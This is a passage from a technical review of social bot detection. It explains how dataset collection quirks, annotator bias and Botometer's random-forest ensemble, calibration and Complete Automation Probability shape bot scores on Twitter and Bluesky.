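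Annotators' politics may affect their labels too. Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021), in *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, showed 151 people 24 Twitter profiles and asked whether each belonged to a human or a social bot. They expected participants to be more likely to call an account a bot if they opposed its politics. Wischnewski (2022) describes the profiles and results in *Misinformation on social media*. The profiles were mock-ups designed to look human, bot-like or ambiguous, and participants could generally tell the human-looking ones from the bot-like ones. Across all participants, political agreement did not significantly affect the labels. The expected bias appeared only among younger participants who had come across social bots before and spent more time on social media.

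Even that result has another possible explanation. *You are a Bot!* (2023) recounts that the researchers suspected experienced users of calling an account a social bot as an insult. Those users' answers would then express dislike, and not necessarily a belief that software runs the account.

Later studies give clearer evidence of bias. In a follow-up with 223 American Twitter users, which Wischnewski also summarises, participants tended to see profiles that shared their politics as more human. *Not our kind of crowd!* likewise found that partisanship distorted American users' ability to identify bots. All these participants were ordinary users, so Hays and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they claim that such work shows annotators are systematically biased. Still, the people who showed the bias in the first experiment were heavy users who already knew about bots, and they seem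 very similar to the people a research group would recruit as annotators. If annotators did label their political opponents as bots more often, a classifier that uses tweet text could learn to treat one side's slogans as evidence of automation.

### Detectors that learn how the data were collected

A detector trained on perfectly labelled accounts can still perform badly. Hays and colleagues took the labels in the standard datasets as correct and asked how much information a classifier needed to reproduce them. They found 58 peer-reviewed papers that had used at least one of these datasets, 22 of them with 50 or more citations, so any flaw in the datasets would affect a good part of the field.

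They mainly used shallow decision trees, which classify an account through a short series of yes/no questions. They allowed at most four questions per account and reported the shortest tree that performed nearly as well as the best one. They compared this tree with the most accurate published classifier for the same dataset, which was often a neural network or a large collection of trees.

The most striking case was cresci-2017, a dataset of 3,474 humans and 10,894 bots. A single question classified 98% of the accounts correctly, two percentage points below the best neural network. (Calling every account a bot would be correct for 76% of them.) One question that works is whether the account ever tweeted the word "earthquake".

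The "genuine" accounts in cresci-2017 came from an earlier project that used Twitter to detect natural disasters, as Cresci and colleagues have confirmed. When people tweeted about an earthquake, an automated account replied to ask for more information, and the people who answered later became the genuine accounts. A classifier that uses the word "earthquake" to identify humans is therefore relying on how the researchers found these accounts. Humans don't generally tweet about earthquakes more than bots do; @LastQuake, for example, is a bot that tweets about them.

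The same thing happened with other datasets. In TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy. Its creators had started from well-known users and followed their connections outward, automatically labelling all verified accounts as human. In caverlee-2011, the honeypot dataset, the account's creation date was an important feature. The researchers had collected spammers over about eight months from December 2009, and active spam accounts tend not to last long, so few of the bots were more than a month old when collection began.

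The table gives the results for all 11 datasets. "Depth" is the largest number of questions the tree uses to classify any account, and "gap" is how far its accuracy falls below the best published figure. The last column comes from a different test, explained below.

| Dataset | Humans | Bots | Depth | Accuracy | Gap | Balanced accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 3,474 | 10,894 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
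| midterm-2018 | 8,092 | 42,446 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| twibot-2020 | 3,632 | 4,646 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| pan-2019 | 2,060 | 2,060 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | – |
| caverlee-2011 | 19,276 | 22,223 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| cresci-2015 | 1,957 | 3,351 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| stock-2018 | 6,174 | 7,102 | 3 | 0.80 | – | 0.56 |
| feedback-2019 | 380 | 139 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| gilani-2017 | 1,939 | 1,492 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
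| yang-2013 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| rtbust-2019 | 340 | 353 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The trees came within ten points of the best classifier on every dataset with a published comparison except rtbust-2019. Researchers had picked out the bots in that dataset by their suspicious retweet timing, but Hays and colleagues didn't have the timing data, so their tree couldn't use it.

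If bots really are this easy to recognise, a rule that works on one dataset should also work on the others. Hays and colleagues tested this by training a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each dataset and testing it on each of the others. They used only features that nearly all the datasets share: the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets, and lists that include the account. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that the classifier labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

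Most of these classifiers did no better than guessing on a dataset they hadn't seen. Some did clearly worse, which can happen when a classifier trained on very active bots and quiet humans is tested on quiet bots and active humans, because it will get most accounts wrong. The better results came mainly from tests on cresci-2017 and cresci-2015. Those two datasets share some accounts, and the same research groups had often collected the datasets that transferred well.

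In a second test, they trained classifiers on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. The last column of the table shows the results. Balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.57 for six of the ten datasets tested. It was 0.77 or higher for three, which again shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The same classifiers scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on accounts from the datasets used in training. Those modest scores suggest that a few basic counts give a classifier little information, and one with Botometer's roughly 1,000 features might transfer better. Hays and colleagues doubt that more powerful models would help much, because simple rules already capture most of what a classifier can learn from each dataset.

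A possible answer from Botometer's makers is that the datasets contain different types of bots and a detector needs a specialist classifier for each. Hays and colleagues also tested this. Simple decision trees separated most types from humans fairly well, with 88% accuracy for self-declared bots and 94% for fake followers. But other simple trees could tell which dataset a bot of a given type came from. For spammers, they picked the right one of seven datasets 97% of the time. The pornographic spammers had usually liked several tweets while the others hadn't, and the Roman election bots tweeted in Italian. A single question separated the two collections of fake followers, also with 97% accuracy. A specialist trained on these collections may therefore recognise the spammers or fake followers in them but miss others of the same type.

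Hays and colleagues conclude that detectors largely learn how researchers collected and labelled each dataset, and that adding more datasets made in the same way won't help much. Yang and colleagues report a near-perfect AUC of 0.99 for Botometer version 4, but they trained it on some accounts from the 14 datasets and tested it on other accounts from the same 14, so a classifier that had learned only the quirks of each collection could also do very well.

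### What newer datasets changed

Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) collected a million accounts for *TwiBot-22*, starting from the Twitter account of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and working outward through followers and followed accounts. They picked users who differed from their neighbours in, for example, age or number of followers, so the dataset is much more varied than a batch of spammers from one campaign.

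Seventeen researchers from the team's own group labelled only 1,000 of the million accounts by hand, with five of them judging each account. The team used 800 of these labels to train seven classifiers, added eight hand-written rules based on features such as spam keywords and verified status, and combined the results into a label for every account. The final labels matched the researchers' labels on 90.5% of the 200 accounts held back for testing.

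Only 14% of the accounts in TwiBot-22 carry a bot label. If the experts' sample had the same share, calling every account human would agree with the experts about 86% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the dataset's labels. If the 9.5% error rate held for the whole dataset, about 95,000 labels would be wrong, compared with about 140,000 accounts labelled as bots. A detector trained on TwiBot-22 mostly learns to reproduce the output of earlier detectors, including their use of verified status.

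High scores are harder to get on TwiBot-22. Of the 35 detectors that Feng and colleagues tried, the best reached 79.7% accuracy on it, although several exceeded 98% on cresci-2017 or cresci-2015. Accuracy is a poor guide even on TwiBot-22, because NameBot, which looks only at usernames, got 70.6% while finding almost none of the bots.

Researchers are still using these data in 2026. *MAG-Bot* (2026) uses TwiBot-22, whose accounts date from early 2022. *CSC* (2026) presents a detector designed for an era of language models, but its main tests use TwiBot-22, TwiBot-20 and a third benchmark. A newer Reddit dataset of bots driven by language models serves only as a secondary check because the format doesn't fit. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) relies on 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts shared on GitHub. The researchers also wanted to test on TwiBot-20, but they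 couldn't complete the application for the full labels in time and had to use a public sample of 100 unlabelled accounts. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, calls the development of datasets "somewhat neglected", which still seems fair.

Some researchers now try to train detectors that work across datasets. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on 13 older datasets and tests it on two later ones, TwiBot-20 and a 2023 set of bots that use language models. The method turns each profile into text and has a language model summarise the account's posts. It then penalises the detector for keeping information that reveals which dataset an account came from, which Hays and colleagues had found easy to extract.

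Qiao and colleagues scored the detectors out of 100 with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results for bots and humans. An ordinary random forest scored about 60 on TwiBot-20 and 23 on the newer bots, while the new method scored about 77 and 94. The penalty accounts for little of this improvement. When Qiao and colleagues removed both the penalty and a related training step, the score on the two test sets combined fell only from 78.3 to 75.9. On TwiBot-20 the new method's accuracy was just under 80%, still below the 82% that Hays and colleagues got by checking whether an account was verified, although their tree had the advantage of being trained on TwiBot-20.

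On Reddit, Sun and colleagues assembled a list of 3,389 bots from users' votes on two ranking sites, one active from 2020 to 2023 and the other running since 2018. Each bot needed at least ten votes, which guards against jokes and isolated mistakes. But the list misses covert bots that work as intended, because users don't recognise them as bots and so never vote on them. The votes lean towards "good bot", and the researchers say that their list mainly represents long-lived, active and benevolent bots. A detector trained on it would have much the same blind spot for covert bots as one trained on declared bots.

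## How Botometer turns an account into a score

Botometer's makers need labelled accounts only to train and test it. To score a new account, the trained system turns the account into a list of numbers, runs them through several hundred small decision trees, and calculates the score from how many trees classify the account as a bot. Version 4 did this for live Twitter accounts from September 2020 until mid-2023.

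### From tweets to numbers

Version 4 started with the account's profile, its 200 most recent tweets, and recent tweets from other users that mentioned it. From these it calculated more than 1,000 features, which Yang and colleagues sort into six classes in *Botometer 101*:

- user profile, such as the length of the screen name, the age of the account and whether it still has the default picture
- friends, which means similar profile data for the accounts it is in contact with
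- network, the pattern of retweets and mentions around the account
- temporal, such as how much the gaps between tweets vary
- content and language, such as the numbers of verbs, nouns and adjectives
- sentiment, such as how happy or agitated the wording is

The list is so long partly because Botometer can derive several features from one quantity. For example, it counts adjectives and also calculates their average frequency and how much that frequency varies from tweet to tweet. An account with only one tweet has no gaps between tweets, so Botometer can't calculate how much those gaps vary. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Botometer sometimes has trouble with inactive accounts because they provide too little data for such statistics.

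The 200-tweet limit also means that the score covers two days for an account that tweets 100 times a day and almost four years for one that tweets once a week. A busy account's score can therefore change from one month to the next even if the same person or program is still running it.

### A forest of decision trees

Each of Botometer's classifiers is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each classify the account separately. The bot score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. If 73 of 100 trees do so, the score is 0.73.

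A toy forest of five trees shows how this works. The questions are invented, but they use the same kinds of features as Botometer.

1. Does the account have fewer than ten followers? If so, bot. If not, does it tweet more than 100 times a day? If so, bot; otherwise human.
2. Has it liked fewer than five tweets, and do most of its own tweets contain a link? If both are true, bot; otherwise human.
3. Does it follow more than ten times as many accounts as follow it? If so, bot; otherwise human.
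4. Does it have the default profile picture? If so, bot; otherwise human.
5. Are the gaps between its tweets almost equal? If so, bot; otherwise human.

| Account | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Tree 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake feed with many followers and a link in every tweet | human | bot | human | human | human | 0.2 |
| Weather bot that posts a link every hour | human | bot | human | human | bot | 0.4 |
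| New user with one tweet, no followers and no picture, who follows 15 accounts | bot | human | bot | bot | human | 0.6 |
| Purchased fake follower that retweets advertisements | bot | bot | bot | bot | human | 0.8 |

The fake follower correctly gets the highest score, but the new user scores higher than two real bots. Each tree applies a reasonable test for spammers and fake followers, and someone who has just joined Twitter resembles those accounts more than the weather bot does.

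In a real forest, an algorithm chooses the questions. Each tree gets its own random sample of the training accounts, and at each step the algorithm picks a question from a random selection of features. Because the trees differ, they tend to make different mistakes, and the vote evens some of these out. The algorithm picks the question that best separates bots from humans, which Botometer's makers measured with Gini impurity:

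$$G = 2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of bots in a group of accounts. A group of 50 bots and 50 humans has an impurity of 0.5, the maximum. If a question splits it into one group with 40 bots and 10 humans and another with 10 bots and 40 humans, the impurity of each is 0.32, so the question has reduced it by 0.18. When the groups differ in size, the larger one counts for more. A question that picks out thousands of similar spam bots therefore beats one that picks out a few hundred art bots.

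### Why version 4 has seven forests

Earlier versions of Botometer put all bots into one class and trained a single random forest. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020) investigated why this worked badly on unfamiliar accounts. They trained forests on one dataset and tested them on another. Humans still got low scores, but so did many bots, so recall fell more than precision.

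Their explanation is that humans behave much the same in every dataset, while different features distinguish each type of bot. In cresci-17, the best feature for recognising traditional spam bots was how much their use of adjectives varied. For bots that promoted political candidates, it was a measure of emotional tone, and for fake followers, it was the number of accounts they followed relative to their number of followers. A forest trained to recognise fake followers might not use any features that help identify a political bot.

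Version 4 therefore has a specialist forest for each of six types of bot: fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, financial bots, "astroturf" (mainly political accounts posing as a grassroots movement) and others. The makers trained each specialist on the bots of its type and an equal number of humans drawn from all the datasets. They trained a seventh, general forest on all the bots and humans, and it mainly serves to recognise humans. They call this arrangement the Ensemble of Specialized Classifiers.

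The seven forests often disagree, so version 4 uses the result from the most confident one. Let $s_0$ be the general forest's bot score and $s_1$ to $s_6$ the specialists' scores. A low $s_0$ is evidence for a human, so the general forest enters the comparison as $1 - s_0$:

$$s'_0 = 1 - s_0, \qquad s'_i = s_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, 6, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i s'_i, \qquad \text{bot score} = s_{i^*}.$$

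In other words, Botometer finds the largest of the seven $s'$ values and reports the original score of the forest that produced it. Three invented accounts show the effect:

| Account | General forest, $s_0$ | $1 - s_0$ | Highest specialist score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art bot | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 (self-declared) | 0.85 |
| Ordinary user | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 (other) | 0.10 |
| Unclear case | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 (spammer) | 0.55 |

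This rule pushes scores towards 0 and 1 because the most extreme score replaces the others. A final score between 0.4 and 0.6 is possible only if no specialist scores the account above 0.6 and the general forest does not score it below 0.4. A single forest has no such step, so its score falls in the middle whenever its trees are about evenly split.

The rule also gives each account six chances to be scored as a bot. A high score from one specialist can outweigh the scores from the other five, and only the general forest can override it. This should help catch more bots, but it could also produce more false positives.

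The makers' tests suggest that it did both. They compared the ensemble with version 3 on six datasets mostly kept out of training. Average recall rose from 42% to 84% and precision from 52% to 64%. Two of the six datasets contained Botwiki bots from the training data, but the ensemble still beat version 3 on both when the makers retrained it without Botwiki.

On the merged test datasets, which contained 9,432 bots and 8,862 humans, recall rose from 77% to 86% and precision stayed at 70%. Because precision did not change, the detector must have flagged more humans as it caught more bots. The figures imply that its false positive rate rose from about 35% to about 39%. Most of the accounts in the merged data came from a dataset of stock-market bots that researchers had recognised by their coordination, so they are unusually hard for a detector that looks at one account at a time. Even so, a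 detector that flags more than a third of the humans in a test is not reliable enough to judge an individual account.

A high score from the self-declared specialist means that the account resembles the Botwiki bots, not that it has declared itself a bot. Because version 4 learned from those bots, it should recognise similar ones better than version 3, which Gallwitz and Kreil tested on Botwiki in 2019. For the same reason, testing version 4 on the Botwiki bots would prove little.

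The ensemble lets its makers add a specialist for a new type of bot without retraining the others. They compared it with version 3 by giving both models up to 800 new examples, 50 at a time, from a dataset neither had seen. The ensemble learned faster than version 3, where more than 67,000 old accounts diluted the effect of the new ones.

### English and language-independent scores

Botometer's content and sentiment features assume that tweets are in English, so they could produce meaningless results for German tweets. For instance, an English list of emotional words might count every "die", German for "the", as a word about death.

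Version 4 therefore returned two overall scores, one based on all the features and one that left out those related to language. According to *Botometer V4* (2020), an announcement from CNetS, the makers' research centre at Indiana University, the website identified the main language in a sample of the account's tweets and chose the matching score. Researchers who used the programming interface had to choose a score themselves.

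Elmas looked at accounts that members of the public had checked with Botometer and found that only 61.8% of those with a known main language tweeted mostly in English. The language-independent score was the right one for the others, although it ignores what an account wrote. A researcher who used the English score to study German politics would have added errors unrelated to bots.

### BotometerLite

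Version 4 was slow because Twitter limited how quickly anyone could download tweets. With one access key, a researcher could check at most 43,200 accounts a day. BotometerLite, released alongside version 4, needs only an account's profile, and Twitter allowed about 8.6 million profile lookups a day. Every tweet also came with a copy of its author's profile at that moment, so researchers could score old collections of tweets without downloading anything more.

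*Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes BotometerLite, a single random forest with 20 features. Eight come straight from the profile: the numbers of tweets, followers, accounts followed, likes and lists, whether the account is verified, and two design settings. The rest are calculated from the profile and include tweets per hour since the account was created, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and the number of digits in the screen name.

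The most elaborate feature measures how random the screen name looks. The researchers collected over two million screen names and calculated how often each pair of neighbouring characters occurs. A name with $n$ characters then has the likelihood

$$L = \left( \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} p(c_k c_{k+1}) \right)^{1/(n-1)},$$

where $p(c_k c_{k+1})$ is the frequency of the pair formed by characters $k$ and $k+1$. This is the geometric mean of the pair frequencies, so long names aren't at a disadvantage. A name such as "xq7zkv" gets a low value because pairs like "xq" are rare.

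BotometerLite does not check whether a bot has declared itself. It uses the length of the profile description but not the words, so "I am a bot" counts only as ten characters.

Yang and colleagues also found that following many accounts and having a long screen name raised an account's bot score, while having many followers, many likes and verified status lowered it. A popular, openly automated feed might therefore get a low score, and a new user who has not yet liked anything might get a high one.

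Choosing the training data took more work than choosing the features. When the researchers trained random forests on one dataset and tested them on another, the AUC was sometimes below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. In those cases, features that indicated a bot in one dataset indicated a human in the other. This may be because the datasets were labelled by different standards, because the models used few features, or both. With few features, accounts that have similar profiles but different tweets can be hard to tell apart.

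Because of these contradictions, adding more data could make the detector worse. Eight candidate datasets were available, which can be combined in 255 ways. Eight of those combinations contain only bots or only humans, so the researchers trained a forest on each of the other 247. They ranked the forests on six tests: cross-validation, four datasets left out of training, and agreement with version 3 on 100,000 random accounts. They then chose the forest whose six ranks had the lowest product.

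The winner used five datasets. The table compares its AUC with that of version 3 and of a forest trained on all eight.

| Test | Version 3 | Five datasets | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Botwiki bots and verified humans | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Accounts from the 2018 US midterms | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| gilani-17 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| cresci-rtbust | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

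The forest trained on five of the datasets did better on every test than the one trained on all eight, so leaving data out clearly helped. No forest had trained on the four "unseen" datasets, but the researchers used them to choose the best of 247 candidates, so the chosen forest would probably do slightly worse on completely new accounts.

The selection also removed 81% of all the bots by rejecting three datasets, which hold spammers caught in traps, pornographic spam bots and purchased fake followers. Of the bots that remained, 88% came from cresci-17, and more than half of the remaining humans were celebrities. BotometerLite's bot examples therefore came largely from one collection, which has known quirks. Yang and colleagues recommend version 4 over BotometerLite where both are feasible, because version 4 analyses more data.

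### What an AUC of 0.99 shows

Version 4's published AUC is 0.99, so among its labelled accounts a bot almost always scores higher than a human.

The makers measured this by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled accounts into five parts, trained the detector on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The model that scored each account had therefore not been trained on it. The result shows that the detector does more than memorise individual accounts and should work well on new accounts that closely resemble the old ones.

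Five-fold cross-validation doesn't measure how the detector performs on kinds of accounts that aren't in the dataset. If a dataset contains 1,000 near-identical bots from one operation, the detector trains on about 800 of them and is tested on the other 200. The collection quirks that Hays and colleagues found are also present in all five parts, so they appear in both the training and test data.

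BotometerLite's AUC was 0.98 in cross-validation but only 0.68 and 0.60 on the two hardest unseen datasets. With the best threshold for each situation, it caught 93% of bots in cross-validation and 68% in unseen datasets.

Version 4's AUC also rose partly because the data changed. In the developers' experiments, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.96 in cross-validation, slightly below version 3's 0.97. It reached 0.99 only after they removed the trap dataset for the public release. The ensemble had given high scores to many accounts labelled as human in that dataset. The developers inspected 50 of these accounts and found most of the labels out of date, because the accounts had since been abandoned, turned to spam or come under the control of other apps. The outdated labels were a good reason to remove the dataset, but removing it also made the test easier.

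At the same time, they added the accounts they had held out for testing to the training data. This probably improved the detector, but it also means that the public version was trained on the accounts on which the experimental version achieved 84% recall. Neither that figure nor the 0.99 measures how well the public version handled unfamiliar accounts. Outside researchers have tested Botometer on their own sets of accounts. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues warn that results on new datasets depend heavily on which ones are used, and that it is easy to pick examples that make any method look bad.

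### Versions, and what remains of the tool

Botometer has changed a great deal since 2014:

| Version | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (BotOrNot) | 2014 | The original detector |
| 2 | by 2017 | More training data |
| 3 | about 2018 | More data and features, calibrated scores, and the Complete Automation Probability |
| 4 | September 2020 | Separate forests for types of bot, and scores without calibration |
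| BotometerLite | September 2020 | Profile data only |
| Botometer X | June 2024 | An archive of old BotometerLite scores |
| Botometer Blue | October 2026 | Scores for Bluesky accounts |

Yang and colleagues warn that scores from different versions are usually not comparable. Version 4's general forest works like version 3, so it can be used to compare the two designs. They rank the labelled accounts in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be identical order), but they can give the same account different scores. The invented art bot above would have scored 0.40 under the old design and 0.85 under the new one, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged it only under the new one. If one study used version 3 in 2019 and another used version 4 in 2021, a higher share of detected bots in the second would not be evidence that bots had become more common.

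Even a single version could change. Version 3 lost 49 of its 1,209 features when Twitter stopped supplying data on time zones and language settings. Researchers should therefore report the version, the date they collected the scores and which language score they used.

Most queries to Botometer came from researchers and developers who checked accounts in bulk. Elmas counted about 251 million queries between September 2020 and June 2023, covering 99 million accounts. Of these queries, 97.5% came from 2% of users. Checks by members of the public peaked in January 2023, declined as Twitter tightened access to its data, and stopped by early July.

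Botometer X, the replacement, looks up existing scores instead of examining accounts as they are now. The scores were calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, the documentation for the official software package from the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), the Indiana University centre that runs Botometer. Users send a list of account names and get back each account's score and the date it was calculated. They don't need a developer account with X.

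An account created in 2024 has no score in this archive, and an account that has changed owners since 2023 has a score that describes its previous owner. Researchers also can't use the archive to check most older studies, because its scores come from BotometerLite, not the versions those studies used. On 100,000 random accounts, the rank correlation between BotometerLite and version 3 was only 0.60. An account that a 2021 study flagged with version 4 may therefore have a low score in the archive, even if both scores were recorded correctly.

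The only way to get a new score for a Twitter account is to supply the account's data. *Botometer Pro Api*, an entry in Indiana University's data catalogue, states that users can have scores calculated from data they supply. That data has been difficult to obtain since 2023.

Botometer is scoring live accounts again, but on Bluesky. OSoMe (2026) announced Botometer Blue on 28 October. It calculates a bot score from profile data, using a model similar to one previously used on Twitter, and a "slop score" for how closely recent posts resemble those of AI-powered bots. The announcement doesn't mention Bluesky's own bot label, give an accuracy figure for the bot score, or identify the accounts used to train it. If those accounts came from Twitter, the detector would have the usual problem of scoring data from outside its training set, and people may behave differently on Bluesky.

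### Detectors that compare accounts with one another

Botometer scores each account separately, though it uses some information about the account's contacts, while other detectors start from the connections between accounts. Graph-based detectors use the network of friends or followers, on the assumption that fake accounts connect mostly to other fake accounts and have few links to real people. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues describe a Facebook system that used this assumption. This approach can expose a fake account with a convincing profile, but it works less well if real people follow the account back. Coordination detectors look for groups of accounts that are improbably similar, for example because they post the same text, retweet the same tweets within seconds or act in the same order. They can catch bots that look normal individually, and they don't need labelled examples. But comparing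 every pair is slow, since 100,000 accounts form about five billion pairs. These detectors also miss bots that work alone, and they can flag people who have agreed to post the same slogan by hand.

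## Turning a score into a probability and a verdict

A bot score ranks accounts by how closely they resemble known bots. Yang and colleagues warn in *Botometer 101* that a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the account is a bot, or that the account is 70% automated. Anyone who wants to act on the score still has to convert it into a probability and decide how high that probability must be to call the account a bot.

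### Why 0.7 is not 70%

If 70% of the trees in a random forest classify an account as a bot, the true share of bots among such accounts could still be 30% or 95%. Measuring that share requires labelled accounts. A high AUC doesn't help, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every Botometer score, for example, would turn 0.7 into 0.49 but leave the AUC unchanged.

Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) found in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* that most of Botometer's original scores fell in a fairly narrow range around the middle. The share of bots rose steeply within that range, so a small difference in score could mean a large difference in the odds that an account was a bot. People who looked up a single account didn't know that scores clustered this way, so they took a middling score to mean that the tool was unsure.

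In response, version 3, launched in May 2018, adjusted the scores to behave more like probabilities, multiplied them by five on the website so that they would look less like percentages, and added the Complete Automation Probability (CAP). Later that year, more than 80% of the visitors who answered a survey on the website said the scores were easy to understand. This is weak evidence that they understood the scores, since people can misread a number and still find it easy to understand. People certainly continued to read the score as a probability. Even Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who tested version 3 and are among Botometer's best-known critics, call its score a "probability estimate".

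### Calibration, step by step

A score is calibrated if about 70% of the accounts scored 0.7 are bots, about 20% of those scored 0.2 are, and so on. To check this, researchers sort labelled accounts into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of bots. Here is an invented example with 1,000 accounts, 150 of them bots:

| Average score in bin | Accounts | Bots | Share of bots | Gap |
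|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of bots against the average score. For a calibrated detector, the points lie on the diagonal. Here they all lie below it, so the scores are too high, and an account scored 0.7 is as likely to be a human as a bot.

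The expected calibration error (ECE) sums up the diagram in one number, the average gap weighted by the number of accounts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\,\text{share of bots}_k - \text{average score}_k\,\right|,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of accounts in bin $k$ and $N$ is the total. In the example it is $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.15$, so the scores are off by 15 percentage points on average.

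Platt scaling is a common way to reduce this error. It is a logistic regression with the detector's score as its only input. In the form that *CSC* uses, a raw score $p$ becomes a calibrated score $q$:

$$q = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The logit turns the score into log-odds, $a$ and $b$ scale and shift them, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. To find $a$ and $b$, researchers score labelled accounts kept out of training and pick the values that make the labels most probable. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, scores move away from the middle, so 0.7 becomes 0.84 and 0.3 becomes 0.16. With $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, all scores fall, and 0.7 becomes 0.46. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the accounts stays the same, and so does the AUC.

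Botometer's makers used Platt scaling to calibrate version 3's scores and checked the result with a reliability diagram of 20 bins. The calibrated scores lay closer to the diagonal than the raw ones. But the accounts in the diagram came from the training data, so the test shows only that the scores fit accounts like those.

A calibrated score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that an account is a bot only in a population with about the same share of bots as the training data. Yang and colleagues describe their training data as roughly half bots, although the datasets they list contain 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans, or 65% bots. Twitter as a whole had a far smaller share.

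Descriptions of version 4 conflict. The tutorial calls its output "raw" scores, while Yang and colleagues, in *Social Bots*, describe Platt scaling as the last step of the calculation. It is unclear which is right, so treating version 4 scores as a ranking is safest.

### What calibration changed for a 2026 detector

CSC combines separate classifiers for an account's text, profile, behaviour and network. One classifier might give 0.9 where another gives 0.6 on equally strong evidence, so CSC calibrates each classifier's scores before taking a weighted average.

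On the TwiBot-22 dataset, calibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.26 to 0.09. The AUC stayed at 0.78, so the detector got no better at telling bots from humans.

The threshold with the highest F1, however, moved from 0.70 to 0.20. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. In a related test of the finished system, replacing its threshold of 0.19 with the usual 0.5 lowered F1 from 0.59 to 0.44 on the same accounts and scores. A threshold chosen for raw scores therefore can't be used for calibrated ones, or vice versa.

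On TwiBot-20, where more than half the accounts are bots, the best threshold was 0.48, and rounding it to 0.5 made almost no difference. So a threshold that works well on one dataset may work badly on another, even with the same method.

If the calibration is about right, a threshold of 0.20 means the detector can flag an account that is four times as likely to be human as bot. That can be sensible for someone who wants a high F1 in a population where bots are a minority, but it would be a bad rule for accusing individual people of being bots.

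Calibrated scores are also only as accurate as the labels used to calibrate them. Most of TwiBot-22's labels came from other classifiers, so a calibrated score of 0.7 on that dataset means there is roughly a 70% chance that the account is labeled a bot.

### From a score to the Complete Automation Probability

Platt scaling builds in the share of bots in the labelled data. CAP replaces this with an assumed share for Twitter as a whole, using Bayes' rule. If $S$ is the account's score, the probability that it is a bot is

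$$P(\text{Bot} \mid S) = \frac{P(\text{Bot})\,P(S \mid \text{Bot})}{P(\text{Bot})\,P(S \mid \text{Bot}) + \big(1 - P(\text{Bot})\big)\,P(S \mid \text{Human})}.$$

$P(\text{Bot})$ is the base rate, which Botometer's makers set at 0.15. They estimated the other two quantities, how common the score is among bots and among humans, from labelled accounts.

Calculating CAP requires a smooth curve, but a finite set of accounts gives a jagged histogram. Sorting the scores into bins left jumps in the curve. A standard smoothing method gave biased results near 0 and 1 because it allows for scores beyond those limits. The developers then tried the Beta distribution, a common choice for numbers between 0 and 1, but it didn't fit. They finally used Bernstein polynomials of degree 40, a flexible family of curves that stay within the range.

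A toy detector makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose that a score $s$ has a density (its relative frequency) of $2s$ among bots and $2(1-s)$ among humans, so that bots mostly score high and humans mostly score low. This detector has an AUC of 0.83, close to the 0.85 that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured for Botometer on their combined data. At a score of 0.7 the densities are 1.4 and 0.6, and with a base rate of 15%

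$$P(\text{Bot} \mid 0.7) = \frac{0.15 \times 1.4}{0.15 \times 1.4 + 0.85 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.21}{0.72} \approx 0.29.$$

If half the accounts in a population are bots, the same score corresponds to a bot probability of exactly 70%, so the toy detector is perfectly calibrated for that population. If only 1% are bots, the probability is 2%.

CAP is therefore usually lower than the calibrated score and closer to what most users want to know. But it depends heavily on the assumed base rate of 15%. That figure is the top of the 9–15% range that Botometer's makers estimated in 2017 with an earlier version of the tool, and Gallwitz and Kreil point out that nobody had checked those results by hand. With a base rate of 9%, the toy account's probability falls from 29% to 19%.

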